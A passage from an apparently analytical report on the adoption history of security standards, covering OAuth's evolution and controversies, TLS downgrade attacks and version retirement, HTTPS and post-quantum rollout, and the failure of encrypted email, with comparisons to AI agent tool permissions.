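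The specification was fixed in about two months, but some of the software took far longer. More than seven years after the advisory, SimpleSAMLphp's *Session fixation attack against the OAuth Request Token approval flow* (2016) warned that the OAuth module in its login software was open to the same attack. The large providers could coordinate a quick fix because they were few and in contact with one another, but nobody could coordinate one for every small program that had copied the original design.

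The IETF published OAuth 1.0a as an informational document, RFC 5849, in April 2010 because its OAuth working group was already preparing a successor for the standards track.

### Bearer tokens replace signatures

That successor, OAuth 2.0, became RFC 6749 in October 2012. It dropped the signatures, so a client could attach a bearer token to an ordinary HTTPS request and rely on TLS to keep the token secret in transit. This was much easier to program, but a stolen token worked until it expired or the service revoked it.

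Eran Hammer-Lahav (later Eran Hammer), who had edited the OAuth 1.0 specification, had opposed this choice since at least 2010. He pointed out that programmers sometimes mistype an address or turn off the check that a TLS connection leads to the right server, either of which can send a bearer token to an attacker.

Yaron Goland answered him in *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*. He argued that a well-designed token does limited damage if stolen, because it expires quickly and names the service it is meant for, so other services will refuse it. He also thought OAuth 1.0's signatures added little once TLS had failed. An attacker intercepting the connection could read everything and rewrite the photo site's unsigned replies. The attacker could probably also repeat old requests, because storing every nonce took too many resources for large services, so they checked only the timestamp.

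Goland's argument was strong for attacks in which the attacker controls the connection. But tokens also leak from server logs, browser histories and stolen databases, which TLS does not protect. An OAuth 2.0 request found in a log may give a thief everything he needs, whereas an OAuth 1.0 request does not reveal the secrets. Goland's defence also depended on tokens being short-lived and limited to named services, but the OAuth 2.0 standard required neither.

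### Hammer's resignation

Hammer was the lead author of OAuth 2.0 until June 2012, when he resigned and took his name off it. He explained why on 26 July in *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (2012). He objected to bearer tokens and to how much the group had left open. The specification did not require a particular token type, an expiry date or a single way for clients to identify themselves, and it did not limit extensions. As a result, he wrote, "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant".

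Hammer blamed the committee's membership. In his account, the web developers who had created OAuth 1.0 left after about a year, and most of the people who remained worked for companies selling to large enterprises. They wanted a framework that would fit their existing systems, and some hoped to earn money by customizing it. This resembles the conflict that Simcoe measured with his "suit-to-beard" ratio, though the account comes from a party to the dispute.

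Hannes Tschofenig, a chair of the working group, gave a less dramatic account in *Re: Oauth blog post* (2012). He wrote that Hammer had stepped down because the group disagreed with him about certain design decisions, especially one on security, and that this happened in other groups too. Another message in the thread addressed OAuth's complexity. Most programmers who use TLS rely on a library, so they never read the specification, and the writer hoped that web developers would treat OAuth the same way.

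That comparison only partly answers Hammer. Two TLS libraries can communicate because the standard specifies what each must send. An OAuth library can hide a lot of detail, but it can't determine which options a particular service uses or make that service use safe ones.

Hammer also made several forecasts, with mixed results. He expected OAuth 2.0 to spread widely for lack of alternatives, and it did. He expected major security failures within a couple of years. Researchers found serious flaws, including an attack on Facebook's login that Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* linked to his warning. But he expected the OAuth name to decline and new communities to produce simpler rivals, and neither has happened on any large scale. He overestimated how much poor security would deter companies from adopting a protocol.

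### Why one framework won without compatibility

By July 2012 Google already required OAuth 2.0 for a growing share of its services, and Facebook was using a draft of it from about a year and a half earlier. Hammer complained that a client written for Facebook was unlikely to work with any other provider. He was probably right, but this mattered less than he thought, because developers who connect to Facebook have to write code for its particular data and features anyway. Adjusting the login adds a little work, which developers will do if they want access to Facebook's users.

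Large providers had little reason to make their versions of OAuth compatible. They still gained from using it, because developers already understood the general procedure and users no longer had to give their passwords to third-party apps. The specification was flexible enough that a provider could adopt it and keep the design it preferred. The industry therefore converged on a framework without agreeing on the details.

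The same flexibility let insecure versions count as OAuth. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) describes a tool that tests a provider's login server for known weaknesses, and reports the results for 100 implementations. According to Philippaerts's *Analyzing OAuth Security*, 80 of these gave access to data or functions, 20 let people log in to other sites, and 75 belonged to websites among the 10,000 most popular. The tool covered 42 threats. The overall failure rate was 33%, and no provider fully protected against every threat.

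The tool seems fairly reliable. When the team actually attempted four of the attacks, the tool's false positive and false negative rates were both about 1.5%. But the team tested only the provider's side, assumed that client programs had no protections, and allowed for attackers as powerful as a government. A failed check therefore doesn't always mean that an ordinary criminal could break in. The team repeated the tests about two years later and found that compliance had improved, though popular services still had weaknesses.

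Innocenti and colleagues (2023) studied the return address to which a provider sends the user's browser after approval, and concluded that good results on compliance checks do not necessarily mean good security. Innocenti's *Look at the source* lists attacks on this parameter from 2014 to 2023.

Client programs make mistakes as well. For *How Secure Is Your OAuth*, the security company CyberArk examined 100 websites that let people log in with accounts from other services. It found that 21 did not properly check "state", a random value that ties an approval to the browser session that requested it. On eight of the 21, an attacker could trick a victim into completing a login that the attacker had started. This flaw is closely related to the 2009 one, and it persisted because a website that skips the check works normally for its users.

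### Repairs since 2012

The IETF has mostly repaired OAuth 2.0 by publishing further documents. One of the most useful is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), from 2015. Its authors had mobile phones in mind, where a malicious app could intercept the code that a user's approval produces and exchange it for a token. PKCE prevents this in three steps:

1. The genuine app invents a long random string and sends the authorization server only a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly reverse.
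2. The server stores the hash with the code that it issues.
3. When the app exchanges the code for a token, it sends the original string. The server hashes the string and checks that the results match.

A thief who has only the code cannot complete the third step. But PKCE has a weak "plain" mode, in which the app sends the string unhashed at the start, so someone who can read that first message can use the string. The IETF's *Minutes IETF125* (2026) record that one participant at the working group's March 2026 meeting proposed dropping this mode and several others agreed.

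Many programmers still don't use PKCE. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) examined programs that participants wrote to connect to Google's OAuth service, some with help from an AI assistant. None of the programs included PKCE. The participants also left secret credentials in their code or in unencrypted files. This was an experiment, not a survey of working products, but Zhou and colleagues also found insecure OAuth in live MCP servers.

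Proof-of-possession tokens address token theft. Hammer had proposed a signed token for OAuth 2.0, but the IETF's *Eran Hammer-Lahav* page lists it among his expired drafts. In 2023, the IETF published DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). A client using DPoP creates a public and a private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The client signs a short statement with the private key for every request, so a thief who lacks that key can't use the token.

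OAuth regained a form of signed request about eleven years after losing it, but only as an option. Flanagan (2026) writes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that many access tokens are still bearer tokens. In September 2026, the working group was discussing another way to sign requests.

RFC 9700, published in January 2025, collects the IETF's security advice for OAuth. It prohibits services from letting apps collect users' passwords, a method that OAuth 2.0 had kept for older software. It also advises against the "implicit" method, which delivers the token through the browser's address bar, and requires PKCE for apps that cannot keep a secret. The document took about eight years to complete, starting around 2017. By July 2026, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni et al., 2026) was already being drafted to cover newly discovered threats.

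### The long wait for OAuth 2.1

By 2019 developers had to read many documents to use OAuth safely. The working group agreed in Singapore that November to combine them into OAuth 2.1, partly because of what McGovern, in *OAuth 2.1*, calls a "maze of documentation". The job should have been simple, since Parecki, Hardt and Lodderstedt (2025), in *OAuth 2.1*, describe the goal as capturing current best practice under one name without defining any new behaviour.

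OAuth 2.1 is still a draft seven years later. Part of the delay came from waiting for RFC 9700, which contains some of the advice the group meant to include and was not ready until 2025. The IETF's *Minutes IETF124* (2025) lists several documents as close to completion in November 2025, but not OAuth 2.1. The seventeenth version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It is 103 pages long, while Hammer had hoped in 2012 that someone would write a "2.1" of about ten pages.

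The group's milestone for sending the draft to the IESG, which approves IETF standards, is the end of December 2026. By mid-September the group had not sent it, and the draft still had no shepherd, the person who prepares a document for that step. The group seems more likely than not to miss the milestone. Even if it submits the draft in December, review and editing would take months, so publication before 2027 is very unlikely.

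The delay in publishing OAuth 2.1 has a limited effect on security because developers can already follow the draft, and MCP has built on it. Publication would make it easier for customers to demand the safer version by name, but it would not shut down existing OAuth 2.0 servers.

### GNAP as a test of lock-in

Some engineers preferred to start again. In 2020 the IETF set up a working group to design the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP), which it published as RFC 9635 in October 2024. A GNAP client contacts the authorization server directly, describes the access it wants and presents its key. The server can then involve the user through a browser or in some other way. The client can request permission for a single transaction and receive separate tokens for several services. GNAP ties tokens to the client's key by default, which is safer than using bearer tokens, but the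 client can ask for a bearer token.

These features would suit the Tokyo booking, but few services have adopted GNAP. One of the better-known users is Open Payments, the Interledger Foundation's system for sending money. GNAP has had only two years to gain users, but Google, Yahoo, Netflix and Twitter were all using OAuth 1.0 less than two years after its release.

The obvious explanation for why GNAP has not replaced OAuth is lock-in. Companies already have OAuth servers, libraries and trained staff, and GNAP's designers did not aim for compatibility with OAuth. A service that switches alone loses the clients that support only OAuth. MCP launched a month after GNAP's publication and had almost no existing users to protect. It still adopted OAuth when it added authorization in 2025, because its users already had OAuth login servers.

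But GNAP's lead in quality has also shrunk. DPoP ties OAuth tokens to a key, and another extension from 2023 lets OAuth clients describe a transaction in detail. As in the earlier worked example, the older design needs a smaller lead in users to stay in place when the difference in quality is smaller. GNAP's slow start is therefore weak evidence that the industry is stuck with a much worse design.

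There is stronger evidence that weak options are hard to remove. A company can add DPoP to its OAuth server and still accept bearer tokens from older clients, and it has a commercial reason to do so. GNAP would have changed the default, which the OAuth extensions keep.

Moving from OAuth 1.0 to 2.0 was easier than moving to GNAP, even though the two OAuth versions were also incompatible. Few programs used OAuth in 2010, the new version was simpler to build, and a company like Google could require developers to use OAuth 2.0 with its services. Switching to GNAP takes more work from a much larger group, mainly to prevent losses that often fall on others.

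### Years to each threshold

The intervals depend on whether the count starts from the first release of OAuth or from the version that won.

| Threshold | Date reached | Years from OAuth 1.0 (October 2007) | Years from OAuth 2.0 (October 2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2012 | 5 | 0 |
| Majority use | About 2012 to 2014 | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 |
| Weak options refused | Not by December 2026 | More than 19 | More than 14 |

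The publication date depends on what a forecaster counts as a standard. It could be 2007 if a specification written outside a standards body counts, or 2010 if an informational RFC does. The range for majority use is an estimate for large public services, based on how widely the biggest companies had adopted drafts by 2012, and could be off by a year or two in either direction.

Individual companies have refused particular weak options, but no group of companies has refused them across OAuth as a whole. A provider can set rules for the programs that use its own service, while a client developer who wants access must accept whatever each provider offers. After 19 years, OAuth's third threshold is therefore still an open case in the split-population formula, and OAuth may reach it eventually or never.

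## Weak encryption options in TLS and how long they lasted

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts web connections and lets a browser check which website it has reached. HTTPS is the ordinary web protocol, HTTP, run over TLS. Unlike OAuth, TLS has passed the third threshold in one important respect, because mainstream browsers now refuse its oldest versions. But that took 25 years, even though TLS and its predecessor, SSL, had no serious rival for most of that time.

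### Netscape, Microsoft and the settlement of 1999

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, designed SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) to protect data such as card numbers sent to websites. It never released the first version, which had serious flaws. SSL 2.0 shipped in 1995 and soon needed fixes too.

Microsoft was trying to overtake Netscape with Internet Explorer. It revised SSL 2.0 and called the result PCT, which only Microsoft's browser and web server supported. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, PCT annoyed the rest of the industry, which complained that Microsoft wasn't interested in working with standards bodies. Netscape didn't want its rival to take over the standard, so it responded in 1996 with SSL 3.0, a more thorough redesign.

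Tim Dierks, who wrote sample code for SSL 3.0 and later edited the TLS standard, recalls in an account reproduced on dotat.at that many people in the industry wanted to avoid a split, so his employer hosted a meeting between the two companies. Both agreed to let the IETF take over the protocol. So that the IETF would not seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work, the negotiators made some changes to SSL 3.0 and renamed it TLS 1.0, which Dierks says "was really SSL 3.1".

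Netscape and Microsoft both had good reasons to settle. Websites already used Netscape's protocol, but Microsoft could put its browser on nearly every new computer. Most online shops wanted customers who used either browser, so a split would have forced them to support two protocols. The deal let Netscape keep most of its design and freed Microsoft from depending on a standard Netscape controlled.

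Freier, Karlton and colleagues (1996) submitted the first draft of *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* in November 1996, and the IETF published the final version, by Dierks and Allen (1999), in January 1999. This took 26 months, close to the average that Simcoe found for IETF standards. In the meantime, websites used SSL 3.0, and online shops chose it over a stronger protocol that the card companies had designed for payments.

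TLS 1.0 changed little from SSL 3.0, but the two could not communicate directly. Entrust's *SSL vs. TLS* (2019) explains that browsers and operating systems therefore supported both and had to choose between them for each connection.

### How a browser and a server agree on encryption

Every connection starts with a negotiation called a handshake. In the versions before TLS 1.3, a typical handshake went like this:

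1. The browser sends the highest version it supports and a list of cipher suites. A cipher suite is a set of algorithms for agreeing on a key and encrypting data with it.
2. The server picks a version and one of the listed suites.
3. The server sends its certificate, which links its public key to its domain name, and any values needed to set up a shared key.
4. The browser checks the certificate and sends its own contribution. Both sides can now calculate the same secret.
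5. Each side uses the secret to compute a checksum of all the handshake messages it has seen, and sends it to the other. If someone altered a message on the way, the checksums don't match and the connection fails.

The fifth step is meant to stop a downgrade attack, in which someone who controls the network tricks both sides into using a weaker option than they would have chosen. But the checksums depend on the secret, so if the attacker can get both sides to use a key weak enough to break during the handshake, he can calculate the secret and forge the checksums. The negotiation is therefore only as secure as the weakest option that both sides can be made to accept.

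Browsers also weakened this protection by retrying failed connections with an older version, because some faulty servers dropped the connection when they saw an unfamiliar version number. An attacker could block each attempt until the browser offered SSL 3.0. The checksums did not prevent this, because the final handshake was genuine. In October 2014, Google researchers published the POODLE attack, which used this method and a flaw in SSL 3.0 to recover secrets such as login cookies, one byte at a time.

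An old option can harm people whose software no longer supports it. The DROWN attack, from March 2016, used a server's support for SSL 2.0 to decrypt some modern TLS connections that relied on the same key. A company's forgotten mail server could therefore put visitors to its well-maintained website at risk if the two shared a key. The researchers estimated that a third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, 21 years after the release of SSL 2.0.

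### Export-grade ciphers

In the 1990s, US law restricted the export of strong encryption. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included "export" cipher suites with deliberately short keys so that American companies could sell their software abroad. Public keys in these suites could be no longer than 512 bits. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but many servers kept the export suites so that old browsers could still connect.

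By 2015 this seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested export suites, but on 3 March researchers announced the FREAK attack. The attacker changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA encryption into a request for the export version, and the server replies with a temporary 512-bit key. The browser should reject a key it did not request, but many accepted it because of a bug. According to Feisty Duck, breaking such a key took hours and cost as little as $100. Some servers also kept the same "temporary" key for a very long time, so an attacker could break it once and use it for many connections.

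Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) lists Internet Explorer, Safari and several versions of Chrome among the vulnerable browsers. Software updates could fix these browsers because the bug was in their code.

In May 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) disclosed the Logjam attack, which exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The attack targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method of agreeing on a secret over a public connection. The server chooses a large prime number *p*, another number *g* and a secret number *b*, and sends *p*, *g* and *g*^*b* mod *p* (the remainder when *g*^*b* is divided by *p*). The browser chooses its own secret *a* and sends back *g*^*a* mod *p*. Both can then calculate *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*, but an eavesdropper would first have to work out *a* or *b*, which is extremely difficult if *p* is large enough.

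The attacker changes the browser's request so that the server uses an export suite and sends a 512-bit prime, then changes the server's reply to name an ordinary suite. The server signs its numbers, but the signature doesn't cover the name of the suite, so the browser accepts it and continues. The attacker now has to find *b* before the handshake ends.

An attacker can do most of that work in advance because it depends only on the prime *p*. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on calculations for each of two common primes, after which they could break an individual connection in a median time of 70 seconds. They could keep Firefox waiting that long by sending it harmless warning messages. About 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of these two primes, because administrators had kept the values that came with their software. The prime built into many versions of the Apache web server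 accounted for 82%.

The share of affected servers depended on which servers the researchers counted:

| Servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, later scan | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS sites among the top million domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | |

The Logjam paper also gives a figure of 4.9% for servers with trusted certificates. The share was higher among mail servers that offered encryption for incoming or relayed mail, 14.8% of which were vulnerable to Logjam.

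After FREAK, the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates fell by more than four-fifths, while the vulnerable share of popular sites hardly changed. A likely reason is that a few large hosting companies ran many of the servers with trusted certificates and could update them together. The popular sites had many separate operators, each of whom had to notice and fix the problem.

Browser makers could act without waiting for those operators. After Logjam, the major browsers began to reject short primes, and Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman. These changes protected people with an updated browser even when they visited a server that still supported export suites. Mail programs and other software needed their own updates.

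### Removing old versions

The IETF took between 15 and 22 years to prohibit each of the first four versions in public use.

| Version | Released | Prohibited by the IETF | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 2011 | 16 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 2015 | 19 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 2021 | 22 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 2021 | 15 |

TLS 1.2 came out in 2008, so operators could have replaced TLS 1.0 and 1.1 well before the IETF prohibited them in 2021. Even after a prohibition, a server will keep supporting an old version until its operator turns it off.

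Entrust remarks that old standards tend to stay until an incident forces them out. SSL 3.0 fits that pattern, since the IETF prohibited it eight months after the POODLE attack. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had known weaknesses but no comparable incident, and removing them took more planning. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop both versions in early 2020, so no company had to drop them before the others.

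By the time of the announcement, about 1% or less of browser connections used the two versions. Mozilla still had to temporarily turn them back on in March 2020 because some government websites with information about the coronavirus needed them. The four companies had nearly all the browser users and waited until use was this low, so makers of agent software may be just as reluctant to block weak services while many customers depend on them.

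### TLS 1.3 and the equipment in between

TLS 1.3, published in August 2018, removed many weak options. It also requires the server to sign the whole handshake, including the choice of cipher suite, which fixes the flaw that Logjam exploited. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 uses an older version, it puts a marker in its reply so that a modern browser can detect a possible downgrade.

The IETF working group had produced the first draft of TLS 1.3 in 2014. Part of the delay came from the firewalls and filters that companies and schools often install to inspect traffic on their networks. Some of these devices blocked any handshake that looked unfamiliar. When Google tried out TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, some Blue Coat filters cut off their users, including pupils with Chromebooks in a Maryland school district, and Google had to turn the new version off.

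The designers solved this by disguising TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. The browser puts the old version number in the usual place and lists the versions it supports in a separate field, which older equipment ignores. The server's reply looks like the resumption of an earlier TLS 1.2 connection. Without this disguise, which had no cryptographic purpose, the new version would have failed for a noticeable share of users.

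Adoption was quick after that. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS 1.3 built in, carried 93.9% of web traffic to Cloudflare that quarter. Cloudflare's network sits in front of many websites, so its figures cover much of the web but not all of it. Gateways that companies put between agents and their tools could cause a similar delay if they reject message formats they don't recognize.

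### How most web pages came to use HTTPS

SSL became the dominant standard for encrypted connections within a few years, but most web pages had no encryption for another two decades. At the end of 2015, only about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS. A website needed a certificate, which usually cost money, and someone had to install and renew it. Banks and shops made the effort, but the owner of a news site or a blog had little reason to, since the harm from an intercepted page fell mainly on the reader.

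Free certificates removed most of the cost. Cloudflare (2026) dates its own offer of free certificates for customers to 2014. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service with backing from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, opened to the public in December 2015. Its main contribution was automation:

1. A program on the web server asks for a certificate for a domain.
2. Let's Encrypt sends the program a random value to put at a particular address on the site.
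3. Let's Encrypt fetches the value from that address, which shows that the program controls the site.
4. It issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, and the program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

Some of the pressure on websites to adopt HTTPS came from Google. In August 2014 it began giving HTTPS pages a slight advantage in search results, though it said this affected fewer than 1% of searches. In January 2017 Chrome started showing the words "Not secure" next to the address of unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

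In Mozilla's figures for Firefox, the share of page loads over HTTPS was about 46% at the end of 2016, 67% at the end of 2017, 77% at the end of 2018 and 81% in February 2020. The search advantage had been in place for more than a year by the end of 2015, when the share was only 40%, so it probably had a small effect by itself. The share grew fastest in 2017, when website owners could get free certificates and faced the first warnings.

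The two causes are hard to separate, and there were others. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance gave large websites a reason to encrypt more of their traffic. A few of those sites account for many page loads, so their decisions could change the figures a lot.

The order of events probably mattered as well. If Chrome had marked every unencrypted page in 2014, users would have seen the warning on most of the web and learned to ignore it. Makers of agent products would face the same problem if they warned users about every MCP server without authentication.

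By July 2026, 98.6% of human traffic to Cloudflare was encrypted, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). China was an outlier at 86.8%, although Cloudflare sees relatively little Chinese traffic. These are shares of requests, so they can't be compared directly with Mozilla's share of page loads or with the share of websites that support HTTPS.

Browsers still allow unencrypted pages. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would ask users before opening a public site without HTTPS, starting with a version planned for a year later. Users would still be able to continue to the site.

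### The switch to post-quantum key exchange

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods browsers and servers have normally used to agree on keys. No such machine exists yet, but someone could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once one is built. Cryptographers have therefore developed post-quantum methods, which they expect to withstand quantum computers. NIST published its first standards for them in August 2024.

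Most browsers use a hybrid of an old method and a new one, so an attacker would have to break both. The hybrid is easy to introduce through the ordinary TLS handshake, because a new browser offers it, a new server accepts it, and everyone else continues with the old method. The negotiation that kept export ciphers in use for so long also lets a better method spread without a coordinated switch.

Cloudflare enabled post-quantum key exchange for all websites on its network in October 2022, but this had little effect until browsers supported it, as PPC Land points out. The share of human traffic using it was still below 3% at the start of 2024, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). Chrome turned it on by default for desktop users that spring, and other browsers followed. The share reached 29% at the start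 of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and passed half in late October, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The latest figure, from December 2026, is 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

Very few people had to act for this to happen, since website owners behind Cloudflare and users whose browsers updated automatically did not have to do anything. Progress was slower where more people had to act. Cloudflare often fetches pages from a customer's own server over a second connection, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) reports that only about 15% of those servers supported the hybrid in September 2026. That figure is a share of servers and the 73% is a share of traffic, so the gap between them does not measure how many visits lose protection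 on the second connection.

Automated programs also lag behind browsers in adopting post-quantum key exchange. According to TechnologyChecker, 57.3% of all requests to Cloudflare in the third quarter of 2026 used it, and bots made 35.5% of all requests. If about 70% of human requests used it, only about a third of automated requests did. Agents often contact tools through software libraries instead of browsers, and their operators may be slow to update those libraries.

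Certificates have not yet switched to post-quantum signatures. These signatures are large, and a certificate usually comes with several, so simply replacing the old ones would slow down every new connection. Engineers are working on a more compact format in which many certificates share a signed record. The format needs new software from certificate issuers, browser makers and server operators. Cloudflare hopes to be ready to issue such certificates by the end of March 2027, but it needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

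Both parts of the migration have become more urgent. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies called for a faster migration after learning of new research that affects some of the cryptography in use, though they did not see an immediate, widespread threat. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The next day, Cloudflare (2026) brought forward the deadline for completing its migration from 2029 to 2027.

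### From first release to each threshold

TLS has had several kinds of adoption problems, and they lasted for very different lengths of time. In this table, the years in brackets count from the first release in each row.

| What spread | First release | Published | Majority use | Weak option refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL and TLS, among encrypted web connections | 1995 | 1999 (4) | By about 1997 (2) | 2020, for versions before TLS 1.2 (25) |
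| HTTPS, among all page loads | 1995 | 1999 (4) | Early 2017 (22) | Not by December 2026 (more than 31) |
| Post-quantum key exchange, among human traffic to Cloudflare | 2022 | 2024 (2) | October 2025 (3) | Not by December 2026 (more than 4) |

The 1997 date is an estimate based on how little competition SSL had. The 2020 date is for mainstream browsers, and the IETF's prohibition followed a year later. The count for post-quantum key exchange starts when Cloudflare enabled it across its network. Including earlier experiments would make the count longer.

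Post-quantum key exchange took three years, compared with 22 for HTTPS, mainly because far fewer organizations had to act. Millions of website owners had to obtain certificates for HTTPS, while a few companies could add post-quantum key exchange to software that already updated automatically. An agent permission rule could therefore spread in a few years if the largest vendors can enforce it in their own products, but it could take much longer if every tool operator has to make changes.

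Even organizations that adopt the new method quickly still have to disable the older cryptography to prevent downgrade attacks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If Cloudflare did that today on its connections to customers' own servers, it would lose contact with about 85% of those servers.

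## Encrypted email and Wi-Fi security

OAuth and TLS both became dominant, so a forecast based only on them would overestimate how often security standards succeed. Encrypted email is a useful counterexample because two standards for it have existed since the 1990s and hardly anyone uses either. Wi-Fi manufacturers, by contrast, had already built the first Wi-Fi security protocol into their products when researchers broke it in 2001, and the industry had to replace it.

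### Two ways to trust a key

An ordinary email passes through several servers, and each of them can read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this. The sender encrypts the message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

Suppose a patient wants to send test results to her doctor. She needs his public key, and she has to be sure it's his, because an impostor who gave her a different key could read whatever she encrypted with it. The two standards solve this problem differently.

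S/MIME, from the late 1990s, uses certificates, much as websites do. A certificate authority checks the doctor's identity or email address and signs a certificate that links it to his public key. The patient's mail program comes with a list of trusted authorities, so it can check the signature without her help. The doctor has to obtain, install and renew the certificate.

OpenPGP grew out of PGP, a program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. A doctor using OpenPGP creates his own keys, which is free and takes seconds, as *Mobile Encryption Gateway (MEG) for Email Encryption* (2017) points out. People who have checked that a key is his can sign it, and a patient who trusts one of them to check carefully can accept it. PGP users call this network of signatures the web of trust. It needs no central authority, but it doesn't help a patient who knows none of the people who signed her doctor's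 key.

Both standards encrypt messages in much the same way. The sender's program encrypts the message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. But the two standards package the keys and the message in different formats, so a program that supports only S/MIME cannot read an OpenPGP message. Converting the format would not be enough, because a program that relies on certificate authorities would not accept the signatures of the doctor's friends.

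*They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of mail program and platform, and 14 of them supported both standards. But even when their mail programs support both, the patient and the doctor still need keys of the same kind.

OpenPGP has also split, with its latest version and a rival called LibrePGP using different key formats. Park and colleagues made or collected 19 OpenPGP keys for post-quantum encryption, including a few deliberately invalid ones. Only three worked with both of the underlying programs that could use such keys.

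### Why so few people encrypt email

A sender cannot encrypt an email until the recipient has a key, so encrypted email has the same first adopters' problem as the security protocols that Ozment and Schechter studied. Competition between the two standards makes the problem worse. If 2% of people had keys, split evenly between the standards, a new user of either could encrypt messages to only about one in a hundred correspondents, rather than two.

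Setting up a key has also been difficult. In the first well-known usability study, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP. Only a third succeeded. Importing an S/MIME certificate took eight or nine steps, depending on the mail program, according to *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013).

Better software would not have solved everything, though. *SoK* (2018), a review of secure email, argues that business products such as Lotus Notes had made S/MIME reasonably easy to use since the 1990s. Those products suited a company that could issue keys to all its staff, but staff could not use them to encrypt mail to outsiders who had no keys.

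The best figures on actual use come from *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022), which analyzed 81.6 million emails from 37,089 users at a large university. Only 5.46% of users had ever used S/MIME or PGP. They signed 2.8% of the emails and encrypted 0.06%, or roughly 49,000 messages. One university may not be typical, but Park and colleagues still relied on these figures in October 2026 when they described such encryption as rare.

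The university's users signed about 47 times as many emails as they encrypted. Encrypting a message requires the recipient to have a key and signing doesn't, so we would expect this difference if the first adopters' problem held back encryption. Mail programs can also sign every message automatically, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

Pairs of S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates could encrypt all their messages to each other, but on average they encrypted only 3.36% of them. People who read their mail in several programs encrypted less, probably because each program needed a copy of the private key. So even if everyone had a key, encrypted email might not reach majority use unless mail programs managed the keys and encrypted by default.

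### How other products met the demand

Most people's email is now safer than these figures suggest, because mail servers can use TLS when they pass messages to each other, without the sender or recipient having to do anything. This protects the patient's results from someone listening on the network, although her mail provider and the doctor's can still read them.

TLS between mail servers is usually optional, so that mail can still reach servers that don't support it. Park and colleagues set up a receiving server that accepted TLS only with post-quantum key exchange but still allowed unencrypted mail. Six of the eight providers they tested could not meet the TLS requirement. Google and Proton held the messages back, while Mailgun, Yahoo, Outlook and Zoho sent them unencrypted. The strict rule therefore made some mail less secure than ordinary TLS would have.

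A domain can publish a policy instructing senders to deliver mail only over TLS, but few do. Park and colleagues cite a scan of 1.76 million domains in which only 0.0124% had activated MTA-STS, one of the two standards for such policies.

People who wanted to hide messages from the provider as well could use another product. WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016. It could do this because one company controlled the software at both ends and could choose the format, distribute the keys and update everybody. *Secure Email* (2021) contrasts this progress in messaging with email, where it says more than 95% of traffic lacks end-to-end encryption.

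These alternatives probably left too little demand to settle the contest between S/MIME and OpenPGP. Some organizations also had reasons to oppose a winner. According to *SoK*, mail providers need to read messages to scan them for spam and malware, and software vendors and buyers kept plain email for fear of choosing the wrong standard. In the split-population formula, a substitute outside the market lowers *p*, the chance that a dominant design ever emerges. A forecaster who started in 2000 and only pushed back the expected date each year would have been wrong for more than 25 years.

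### How researchers broke WEP

Wi-Fi's original security protocol was WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), part of the 1997 wireless networking standard. It was meant to make radio links about as private as a cable. Everyone on a network normally shared one secret key.

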